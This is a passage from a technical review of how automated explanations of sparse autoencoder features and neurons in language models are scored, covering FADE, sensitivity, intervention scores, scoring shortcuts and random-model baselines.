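The two measures can differ widely on the same data. Suppose 10 of 500 rated passages fit the explanation, and 10 unrelated passages have higher activations. The fitting passages still rank above the other 480, so responsiveness is 0.96. But the top ten passages are all unrelated, so purity is only 0.33.

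The fourth measure, *faithfulness*, concerns the feature's effect on the output. The software multiplies or sets the feature's activation at several strengths while the subject model writes, and a language model judges how often the concept appears:

faithfulness = max(*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀, 0) / (1 − *R*₀)

*R*₀ is the share of outputs with the concept when the feature is off, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest share at any strength. If *R*₀ is 10% and *R*ₘₐₓ is 28%, faithfulness is 0.2.

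Puri and colleagues give examples of how the first three measures point to different problems:

| What went wrong | Low scores |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on "under someone's belt", but the explanation is "belt" | Clarity |
| The feature is active on "each", but also on many unrelated words | Clarity and purity |
| The explanation gives the main meaning of a feature that has several | Purity |
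| The explanation is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

In the first example, responsiveness and purity are both high even though the explanation is too broad, possibly because the word is rare. Of the 500 passages rated for each feature, 50 have the strongest activations and the rest come from lower ranges, where few are likely to mention a belt of any kind. Clarity falls because a model asked to write about belts will produce many leather ones.

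The ratings contain errors. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages where GPT-4o found no trace of the concept. It disagreed on the other 7%, about 16,000 passages, compared with only 19,716 where GPT-4o found the concept clearly present. Purity would be unreliable if many of those disagreements were ratings of 2 (clearly present), but some were probably ratings of 1, which FADE discards.

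FADE supports the suspicion that simulation scores miss important faults. Puri and colleagues applied it to Transluce's descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They had used FADE to improve their prompts, which favours their descriptions in this comparison but doesn't explain the low purity of Transluce's highest-scoring descriptions.

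### When the feature is at fault

If text fits an explanation but doesn't activate the feature, the explanation may be too broad, or the feature may have gaps that no sensible explanation could describe. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate feature for algebra.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure these gaps without using an explanation. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. In early trials they also gave the model an automated explanation, and fewer of its texts activated the feature. They attribute this to explanations that were too general, which made the texts less like the originals.

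They tested 2,061 features from an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity, but some with good interpretability scores did not. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's test, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (just under 2%) on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability score was only 0.24.

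To check whether the new texts were simply poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed annotators 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating passages and texts for other features, without telling them which was which. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. So at least for features with high interpretability scores, poor imitation does not explain most of the failures.

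If a feature is inactive on half the texts that any reader would say belong to it, those texts are ideal near-misses by the usual definition, and a correct explanation loses points for accepting them. A low score on near-misses can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the feature is erratic. Measuring the feature's sensitivity first would help to separate the two cases.

Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 for those with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Puri and colleagues also found lower scores for an SAE with 65,000 features than for one with 16,000. With their own explanations, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, responsiveness from 0.78 to 0.71, and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. Detection scores, by contrast, have generally risen with the number of features.

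These results can all be correct. The features of a larger SAE tend to be narrower and harder to describe exactly, but a rough description is enough to tell the passages that activate them from random ones. Part of the advantage of large SAEs on detection may therefore come from the easy counterexamples. The evidence for a decline also has weaknesses. Puri and colleagues compared only two SAEs, which differed both in size and in the number of features active at once (about 71 and 114). Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that stopped being active when the passages were shortened. That removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the averages describe different portions of each SAE.

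## Scoring what a feature does to the model's output

All the tests described so far, except FADE's faithfulness measure, concern the text that activates a feature. An explanation can pass all of these and still be wrong about what the feature does once it is active.

An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, and its decoder determines what the feature passes on to later layers. Liu and Deng describe these as reading and writing, and point out that either side may be interpretable without the other. Later layers may also not use what a feature passes on. For example, a neuron could track the years mentioned in a text without influencing the model's answers about years.

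### The reputation feature

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. Its detection score is 0.6, while about three quarters of the features they tested in SAEs of this kind scored at least 0.63.

An output feature causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in words. To predict from the text when the feature will be active, a scorer has to work out what the subject model is about to write, which may require reproducing much of the subject model's own computation. Describing the feature's effect may only require noticing that it keeps making the same few words more likely.

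### From altered text to a score

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline includes an intervention score for such features. For each feature, they take 40 passages of 64 tokens in which it is active and cut each one off at the first active token. They use ten of the resulting prompts to write the explanation and 30 to score it.

The software raises the feature's activation at the end of each of the ten prompts and lists the tokens whose probability increases most. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the prompts and these lists, then writes a short summary, such as "numbers".

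For each scoring prompt, the subject model writes up to eight tokens normally and another eight with the feature's activation raised throughout. The scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads each text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the software looks up how probable the scorer finds the explanation as the next words. The score is

*S* = average over prompts of [log *p*(explanation | altered text) − log *p*(explanation | normal text)]

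Suppose the explanation is "reputation", and its log-probability is −9 after the normal text and −6 after the altered text, a difference of 3. If a second prompt gives a difference of 1, the score is the average, 2. Subtracting the log-probability after the normal text matters because these prompts come from places where the feature is naturally active, so the model may well have written about reputation anyway.

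### Interventions of equal strength

A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature easy to describe. If the software raises the activation far enough, the model may write the same word over and over, whatever the prompt, and naming that word is then a nearly perfect explanation. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by the KL divergence, which summarises how far the altered probabilities for the next token are from the normal ones:

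strength = average over prompts of Σ *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

The sum is over all possible next tokens, where *p* is each token's normal probability and *q* is its probability after the intervention. Suppose the model normally assigns the word "reputation" a probability of 5%, and the intervention raises this to 50% while scaling down the probabilities of all other words by the same factor. The divergence is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.5) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.5), or about 0.49. Raising the probability to 90% would give about 1.99. For each feature, the software adjusts the change in activation until the divergence is within about 10% of a chosen target.

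### Random features and fuzzing scores

At the same intervention strength, real SAE features in layer 32 scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights, and the gap grew as the interventions got stronger. Paulo and colleagues also shuffled the explanations among the features, which lowered the scores. So the score depends on both the feature and the explanation, as it should.

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. On average, features that were harder to explain from their activating text were a little easier to explain from their effects. But there was little correlation in early layers, where intervention scores were low throughout, or in layer 41, where Paulo and colleagues could not explain why.

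The negative correlation is between scores for two different explanations of each feature. The explainer wrote one from activating passages, for fuzzing, and the other from the tokens that the intervention made more likely. The result suggests that some features with poor fuzzing scores have effects that can be described. It doesn't measure how well an explanation written from passages predicts those effects, which would require testing the same explanation both ways.

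### Descriptions written from the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One of their examples is a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they raised its activation, the model wrote about war. The feature promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which explains both observations, but neither observation alone would suggest the other.

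They compared the usual descriptions, written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, with two kinds written from its effects:

- *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The explainer reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
- *TokenChange* runs 32 short random passages through the model, sets the feature to a high activation, and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

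VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication and no text. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the methods in two ways, either giving the explainer all the raw data at once or joining the three finished descriptions.

Each description then went through two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation, using only the highest token activation in each sentence. In the output test, the subject model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four intervention strengths, producing 12 texts for the feature and 12 for each of two random features. GPT-4o mini read the three sets and chose the one that best matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the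 time.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The "main stream" is the list of activations that the model passes from layer to layer.

| Description based on | Gemma 2 2B, SAE on the main stream | Gemma 2 2B, SAE on neuron layers | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on the main stream | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
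| Strongest passages | 57 / 49 | 50 / 35 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| VocabProj | 50 / 57 | 21 / 37 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
| TokenChange | 45 / 55 | 22 / 40 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| All three, raw data | 67 / 65 | 56 / 49 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |
| All three, joined | 58 / 67 | 32 / 50 | 29 / 75 | 85 / 45 |

Passage-based descriptions outperformed both output-based methods on the input test in every column, but mostly did worse on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report this pattern for all models and feature types, although their own figures show that on Llama's SAE features, passage-based descriptions did as well as TokenChange on the output test and better than VocabProj.

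For Gemma, the best combination beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on each test. Scores rose on the input test too, so information about a feature's effects also helped describe what activates it. The gains on Llama were smaller, and for its neurons no combination clearly beat the best single method on either test.

The neurons are the clearest case of descriptions that predict activation but not effect. Passage-based descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time and the output test 37% of the time, only just above chance. Transluce's descriptions of the same neurons, chosen for their high simulation scores, passed 90% and 39%. Selecting for simulation scores therefore improved input results but did not clearly improve output results. Neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so even a useless description should pass the input test about half the time, which makes the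 86% less impressive. No method exceeded 46% on the neurons' output test, so part of the difficulty is that a single neuron's effects are hard to describe.

The two kinds of description often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them for 100 Gemma features and judged them similar for 41. For another 23, the two described different aspects that together gave a fuller picture, and for 23 more, the output-based description was a more general version of the other. For the remaining 13, the two had no clear connection. The researchers compared only descriptions that had passed both tests, so descriptions of all features would probably agree less often.

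Output-based descriptions can also help with features that never activate in the collected text. The researchers used them to construct prompts for 1,850 silent Gemma features, and activated 62% of those in the main stream but 9% of those in the neuron layers. Most of the successful prompts were the beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token. These results show that the features can activate, but not that they play a part in ordinary writing.

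Some explainers now use information about both what activates a feature and how it affects the output from the start. The agent in *automating interpretability with agents 2* can look up the tokens that a feature promotes and change the feature's activation while the model generates text.

### Swapping neurons in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues had already tested whether OpenAI's explanations identify neurons that the model uses. They used an interchange intervention, in which GPT-2 XL processes "The year after 2023 is" but the software replaces a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

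They applied this to groups of neurons whose explanations concern numbers, verbs, expressions of time or locations. These concepts account for about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of OpenAI's explanations. The tasks included converting miles, changing a verb to the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how confidently OpenAI's explanations linked them to it, swapped a growing share from the top of the list, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

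On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. The only exception was neurons explained as responding to numbers, which did better. Someone who wanted to edit the model's knowledge of capitals would have got little help from the explanations in finding the right neurons.

The test included a third way of choosing neurons, by how closely their activations correlated with the relevant words in the test inputs. This worked far better than using the explanations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Activations can therefore help show what a neuron does, and OpenAI's explanations lacked much of that information. But this method had the advantage of using the same inputs as the test.

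Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping one neuron was enough to change the answer. This may be because the model spreads concepts over many neurons, in which case even a perfect explanation of one neuron would fail this test. They also tested only two tasks per concept, and a neuron that has no effect on unit conversion may affect other tasks. The results are strong evidence against using these explanations to choose neurons for editing, but weaker evidence that the neurons have no role.

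### What an activation score implies

A high detection, fuzzing or simulation score supports a claim about when a feature is active, but not the claim that raising the feature will make the model write about the concept in its label. Someone who wants to steer a model towards writing about business might choose a feature that activates on business passages, then find that raising it produces texts about war.

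A low score doesn't show that a feature is meaningless either. Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7 for clearly interpretable features would have excluded the reputation feature. Excluding such features is harmless when the aim is to collect features with recognisable activating text, but it would be a mistake to dismiss them as noise, or an SAE with many of them as a failure, without checking their effects on the model's output.

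Features with recognisable effects on particular tokens may be common. Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of Gemma 2's features promote a small group of closely related tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. The exact shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting samples, but the trend across layers held when they varied the thresholds.

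### Objections to intervention scores

Raising a feature's activation may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and its output would then be weak evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength. Holding the KL divergence constant limits the size of the change but doesn't rule this out. Removing an active feature is a better check. Liu and Deng did this for 100 features per layer that their weight calculation linked to particular tokens, setting each feature to zero on the passage that activated it most and measuring the change in its main token's logit. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer, the change was larger than when they removed a comparable feature without a clear group of tokens. Typical changes were 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. So for features of this kind, the predicted effects also occur at natural strength.

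Intervention scores also miss effects that do not soon appear in the generated text. A feature in an early layer may act mainly by changing other features, and eight tokens of text may not reveal that. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can also change which earlier words the next layer uses, without promoting any recognisable token. A low intervention score, like a low detection score, therefore does not prove that a feature is meaningless. Comparisons between layers also partly reflect how close each layer is to the output.

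The output test, like detection, can give a vague description a high score. The judge only has to tell a feature's texts from those of two random features, so "conflict" might do as well as "war". Replacing the random features with ones that have similar decoder directions, as Paulo and colleagues suggested for detection, would penalise such descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their output test is fairly noisy and that their descriptions are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. They used thousands of features to reduce the noise in the averages, but that doesn't make the result for any single feature more certain.

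## How high a score can go without a good explanation

The usual baseline for a score is chance, which is 0.5 for detection and fuzzing and 0 for simulation. Chance is too low a baseline if the software builds activating and non-activating test passages differently, because a scorer could then tell them apart without the explanation. Even when the explanations are good, a high average may reflect patterns in the text that an untrained network would also pass on. Checking for these problems requires baselines other than chance.

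### Shortcuts in the marks

Chen looked for shortcuts by writing rules for answering the questions given to the scorer. The rules use only the construction of the test items, such as the positions of the marks or the order of the passages, and ignore the explanation and the words of the passages.

The main test used 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small. Each run has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. The software cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91% of them. It marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, so the middle token nearly always has a mark. In the non-activating passages, it picks positions with a random number generator but resets the generator before each passage, so the marks land on the same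 positions every time, and almost never on the middle token.

A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The original scoring models, which were language models using the explanations, averaged 0.838. The rule did better than Llama 3.1 70B on 437 of that model's 500 runs and worse on 23.

The number of marks also distinguishes activating passages from non-activating ones. Activating passages have 1.9 marks on average and non-activating passages have 3.6, because the software bases the number of false marks on all of a feature's active tokens, including those that activate too weakly to be marked. A rule that labels a passage as activating whenever its number of marks differs from the fixed number in non-activating passages scores 0.969.

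The result for the middle token is less certain than the one for the number of marks. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the scoring code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the positions in the non-activating passages differed each time, the middle-token rule would score about 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be clear. The 0.969 for the number of marks doesn't depend on those positions.

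Other pipelines allow different shortcuts. Neuronpedia's newer runs for 12 features of Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the strongest activation can fall anywhere, so the middle-token rule drops to 0.552. But the non-activating passages have about twice as many marks as the activating ones (19.9 against 9.2), and counting marks works even better than before. Delphi's current version always marks non-activating passages at the same position, three quarters of the way through, where only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark.

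The table compares the rules with the scorers on the same items. Chen built the delphi items locally, so those items have no published scores.

| Test items | Rule | Rule's score | Scorer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | Accept if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | Accept if the number of marks is unusual for a non-activating passage | 0.969 | 0.838 |
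| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | The same count rule | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi fuzzing, default settings | Reject if the fixed position has a mark | 0.978 | – |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

Detection avoids the fuzzing shortcuts because it shows passages without marks. SAEBench also cuts its passages around the strongest activation, but they contain no marks for a rule to use.

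### The limit for rules that read only marks

How well such rules can do depends on how differently the software marks the two groups of passages. For any rule that uses only the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + *D*), where *D* = ½ × Σ |*p*₊ − *p*₋|

The sum runs over every possible pattern of marks. For each pattern, *p*₊ is the fraction of activating passages that have it, and *p*₋ is the fraction of the other passages that have it. *D* is 0 if every pattern is equally common in the two groups, and 1 if no pattern occurs in both.

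If we consider only whether the fixed position in delphi is marked, there are two patterns. The marked pattern has shares of 0.043 and 1, and the unmarked pattern has shares of 0.957 and 0. *D* is ½ × (0.957 + 0.957) = 0.957, so the limit is about 0.978. The rule in the table reaches this limit.

Chen also used the formula to derive a fix, which is to have the software mark each non-activating passage in the same pattern as a randomly chosen activating passage of the same feature. *D* would then be 0 on average, and no rule of this kind could be expected to beat 0.5, so a scorer could do better than chance only by reading the words. Chen did not build or score such a test set.

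### Position and order in simulation

Cutting passages around the strongest activation also makes simulation easier. Consider a rule that predicts 1 for the middle token of every passage and 0 for all other tokens. Its score is

*r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) × √[*π*(1 − *π*)] / *σ*

The explanation doesn't appear in this formula, where *m*₁ is the average activation of the middle tokens, *m*₀ is the average activation of the other tokens, *π* is the share of tokens in the middle, and *σ* is the standard deviation of all the activations.

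Suppose that a feature's activation is 10 on the middle token of each of the 20 activating passages and zero on every other token, including all those in the five non-activating passages. Then *m*₁ is 8, *m*₀ is 0, *π* is 1/17 and *σ* is about 2.12, which gives a score of 0.89. Real features are active on other tokens too, so the rule's average score on Neuronpedia's passages was lower, at 0.732. On the 49 features used to compare it with simulators, the rule averaged 0.720, higher than both Jev (0.478) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.386).

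OpenAI's test set has no such pattern within passages, but it mixes strongly activating passages with random ones, so a simulator can raise its score by recognising the strongly activating ones. In the earlier eight-token example for the pooled correlation, a rule that predicts 1 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second scores 5 / √(87.5 × 2), or about 0.38.

Any pooled correlation splits into a part earned within passages and a part earned between them:

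*r* = *r*_w × √(1 − *η*²) × √(1 − *η̂*²) + *r*_b × *η* × *η̂*

*r*_w is the correlation between the true activations and the predictions after subtracting their respective passage averages. *r*_b is the correlation between those averages, weighted by passage length. *η*² is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between passages, and *η̂*² is the same share for the predictions.

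The simulator in the earlier example predicted (0, 5, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) and scored 0.88. For those predictions, *r*_w is 0.87, *r*_b is 1, *η* is 0.38 and *η̂* is 0.54. The within-passage part of the score is 0.68 and the between-passage part is 0.20, so most of the score came from finding the right token.

A rule that predicts one value for a whole passage can't capture variation within passages, so its score can't exceed *η*. In the example, the rule reached this limit, 0.38. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons in Chen's sample, the limit averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's average score of 0.160. Reaching the limit requires the true average activation of each passage, but because OpenAI's files list the strongest passages first, a rule can achieve much of that score using only their order. The first-five rule in the table scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

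GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut. The comparison shows only that a pooled score of 0.16 isn't evidence that a simulator can find the right tokens. The correlation within passages, which was 0.143 for GPT-4 and 0.165 for Jev, is better evidence. Only 0.010 of Jev's 0.037 lead in the pooled score came from within passages. Jev also had access to the whole passage, while GPT-4 predicted each activation from the text up to that token. This made little difference, since Jev's score on 100 neurons fell only from 0.185 to 0.182 when Chen hid the later text.

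### Whether scorers use the shortcuts

The scorer may not use a shortcut that exists in the data. The simplest check is to shuffle the explanations, so that the scorer gets each feature's passages with another feature's explanation. A scorer that relied on marks or positions would still do well.

When Paulo and colleagues shuffled the explanations for fuzzing, the median score was 0.51, so their scorers can hardly have been relying on the marks. Shuffling the explanations lowered Jev's average on OpenAI's neurons from 0.197 to 0.017, so Jev does use them, even though it scored lower than the rule based on passage order. Two smaller open models of the same type as Jev scored 0.012 and 0.000 on the same neurons, no better than with shuffled explanations.

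Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it passes two tests. The scorer must do better than every explanation-free rule on the same items, and it must lose that lead when the explanations are shuffled. The first test shows how much of the score can be achieved from the test items alone, and the second rules out a scorer that ignores the explanation.

Items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer are more direct evidence, but in Neuronpedia's runs for another 50 GPT-2 features, each of three language models judged only 16 of them. Eleven were activating passages with no mark on the middle token, and the models correctly accepted nine or ten of these. The other five were non-activating passages with a mark there, and the models correctly rejected all five. Their answers on these items therefore mostly went against the middle-token rule.

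The models' accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the count rule also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The models may have been using the number of marks, or features with a few sharp activations may be easier for both the models and the rule. Chen does not determine which.

### Passages without the shortcut

Testing scorers without the position shortcut requires passages in which the strongest activation can be anywhere. Joining several of the old passages leaves the shortcut in place. When Chen joined them in groups of four, the activations were in the middle of each quarter, and a rule that predicted activity at those four places scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

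Cutting new passages at random places kept a rule based only on token position from scoring well. For 49 features, Chen took 64-token passages from web text, about half of them around an activation and half at random. When the rule had to use the same position for every feature, the best position scored only 0.015, even though it was chosen afterwards using the true activations. Choosing the best position separately for each feature raised the score to 0.171, but no real rule could do that without knowing the true activations.

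| Simulator or rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanations | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanations | 0.019 |
| Best position for each feature | 0.171 |
| Best position shared by all features | 0.015 |

Jev passes both of Chen's tests here, and 0.285 of its 0.331 comes from within passages, so it must have been using the explanation to find the right tokens. Llama 3.1 8B clearly uses the explanations too, but its lead over the best position for each feature is too small to be reliable. Both results are for simulation. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for fuzzing, because the test set with matched marks doesn't exist.

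### Whether the shortcut changes the ranking

Inflated scores matter less if they don't change how the features rank, because someone who keeps the highest-scoring half would still keep the same features.

Chen tested this with Jev's scores for the same 49 features and fixed the criterion before running the analysis. The shortcut would count as harmful if Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages correlated more strongly with the middle-token rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the randomly cut passages. The shortcut did not meet this criterion, because the rank correlation was 0.51 with the rule's scores and 0.73 with Jev's scores on the randomly cut passages. After Chen controlled for the rule, the correlation between Jev's two sets of scores was still 0.71.

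This doesn't prove that the order is safe. Two halves of the same set of passages agreed at about 0.9, so 0.73 could reflect some reordering. In a simulation with made-up rankings, the test began to detect harm only when the shortcut made up 60% of the mix, so it would miss a moderate effect. The test also covers only one scorer and one SAE.

The scores did drop on the new passages. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the new ones, with lower scores for 44 of the 49 features. Some of this drop may be due to other differences, since the new passages are almost four times as long and a larger share come from random places in the text. Either way, averages from the two kinds of passage aren't comparable.

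Chen also checked whether the shortcut changes which explanation of a feature scores highest. Neuronpedia has 105 explanations for the 49 features, and the same one scored highest in both sets of passages for 36 features, compared with about half expected by chance. But the top explanation differed between two halves of one set about as often as it did between the two sets. Ten passages per feature are too few to tell whether the shortcut changes the top explanation.

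### Language models that have learned nothing

The average score can mislead even when the scorer uses every explanation properly and the test items are fair. People use high averages to argue that an SAE has found concepts its subject model learned. That argument fails if an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing scores equally well.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put this to the test with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

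- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, both with and without the original token embeddings
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word looks different every time

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons, with 32 active at once. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features per SAE and scored them by their AUROC on fuzzing and detection.

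The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. On the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as models got bigger. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the number of features.

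The control helps explain the result. In a random model, the word "trainers" still produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. One such feature from the untrained 6.9B model was most active on "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, training simulators and running shoes, which have little in common except the word. In the control, a word no longer has a consistent embedding, and these simple features disappear.

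A simple calculation supports this account. Suppose the numbers entering a layer are *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of properties of the text, nearly all zero, and *D* mixes them into a shorter list. If the layer multiplies *x* by a matrix of random weights *W*, the output is *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. *WD* mixes the same sparse list in a different way, and an SAE may still be able to recover it. Real layers do more than multiply, and in some of Heap and colleagues' small experiments a random network made its input look sparser. They leave open how much preserving sparsity and increasing it each contribute in full-sized models.

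### Features for single words

The features of trained and random models do differ in a way that the average score hides. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* × log *p*

where *p* is a token's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest passages. A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. If the activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is log 8, or 3 bits.

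Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in random models. Random models could get high scores for features tied to one or two tokens, but their scores fell as entropy rose. Only trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations. Those features are better candidates for something the model learned, although entropy is a crude measure of abstraction and a random scatter of tokens also has high entropy.

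Harder counterexamples would not remove the problem. If a feature is active only on the word "trainers", the explanation "the word *trainers*" is correct and deserves a high score on any test. The scores may therefore be right about the labels, but their average doesn't show whether the model has learned anything. Researchers who claim that it has should also report the score for a random version of the same model. If the trained model scores clearly higher, its score can't come only from the text and the architecture.

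How far trained models outscore random ones seems to depend on the pipeline. *SAEBench* repeated the comparison on Pythia 1B and found slightly higher interpretability scores for the trained model. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays replies from Adam Karvonen, one of SAEBench's creators, and other researchers, who considered the results valid but thought the scoring pipeline explained part of them. This second-hand account fits the small gap in *SAEBench*. According to Heap and colleagues, earlier work on single-layer models also found that interpretability scores separated trained models from random ones.

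By contrast, the more recent *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high detection scores for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2. It also offers another way to tell this model from a trained one, by retraining the SAE from a different random start and checking which features reappear. On the random model, the features did not reappear. So detection scores can be high even for features that depend on the random start of the SAE's training.

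Heap and colleagues tested one family of models with one text collection and one explainer. Their result is a reason to doubt that a high average score proves a model has learned concepts. They don't claim that SAEs fail on trained models, and their result doesn't show how many of a trained model's features represent more than single words.

### SAEs with random parts

Another baseline keeps the trained language model but prevents the SAE from learning properly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first used artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, with only some active in each example. Three of four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct its input well even when most of its features are wrong.

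For real models nobody knows the right directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- *Frozen decoder*: the features' directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's directions stay random, so the SAE can learn only the threshold at which each feature becomes active and the decoder.

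The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at once. For each of 200 features per SAE, GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation from up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly, then used it to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages. The score was the share it classified correctly.

For one common SAE design, the ordinary version scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. Some features of the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder versions looked abstract, with explanations about deadlines or about words for kindness. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high interpretability scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

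The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because detection depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder was free to learn in both decoder versions. An SAE can learn exactly when to activate a feature for deadlines even if the direction that feature adds to the output is partly random.

The limit of 0.8 also leaves the decoder considerable freedom to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of their random directions starting that close to a given true direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 would reflect a great deal of learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried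 limits of 0.9 and 0.95, but they report only reconstruction, probing and editing results for those.

The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for interpretability scores, because its features' activation patterns come from random directions. It did much worse, though about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7, which is a lot for untrained directions. A random direction in a trained model can pick out related passages, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT, so a single well-explained feature is poor evidence that its SAE has learned anything. But an SAE whose features mostly score around 0.9 has clearly done better than this baseline.

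The claim that the handicapped SAEs "match" ordinary ones is also too strong for the other measures. The ordinary SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, and on editing facts in the model. They were always better at rebuilding the original activations. The interpretability scores come from a single run without a significance test, so the difference of 0.02 could be noise.

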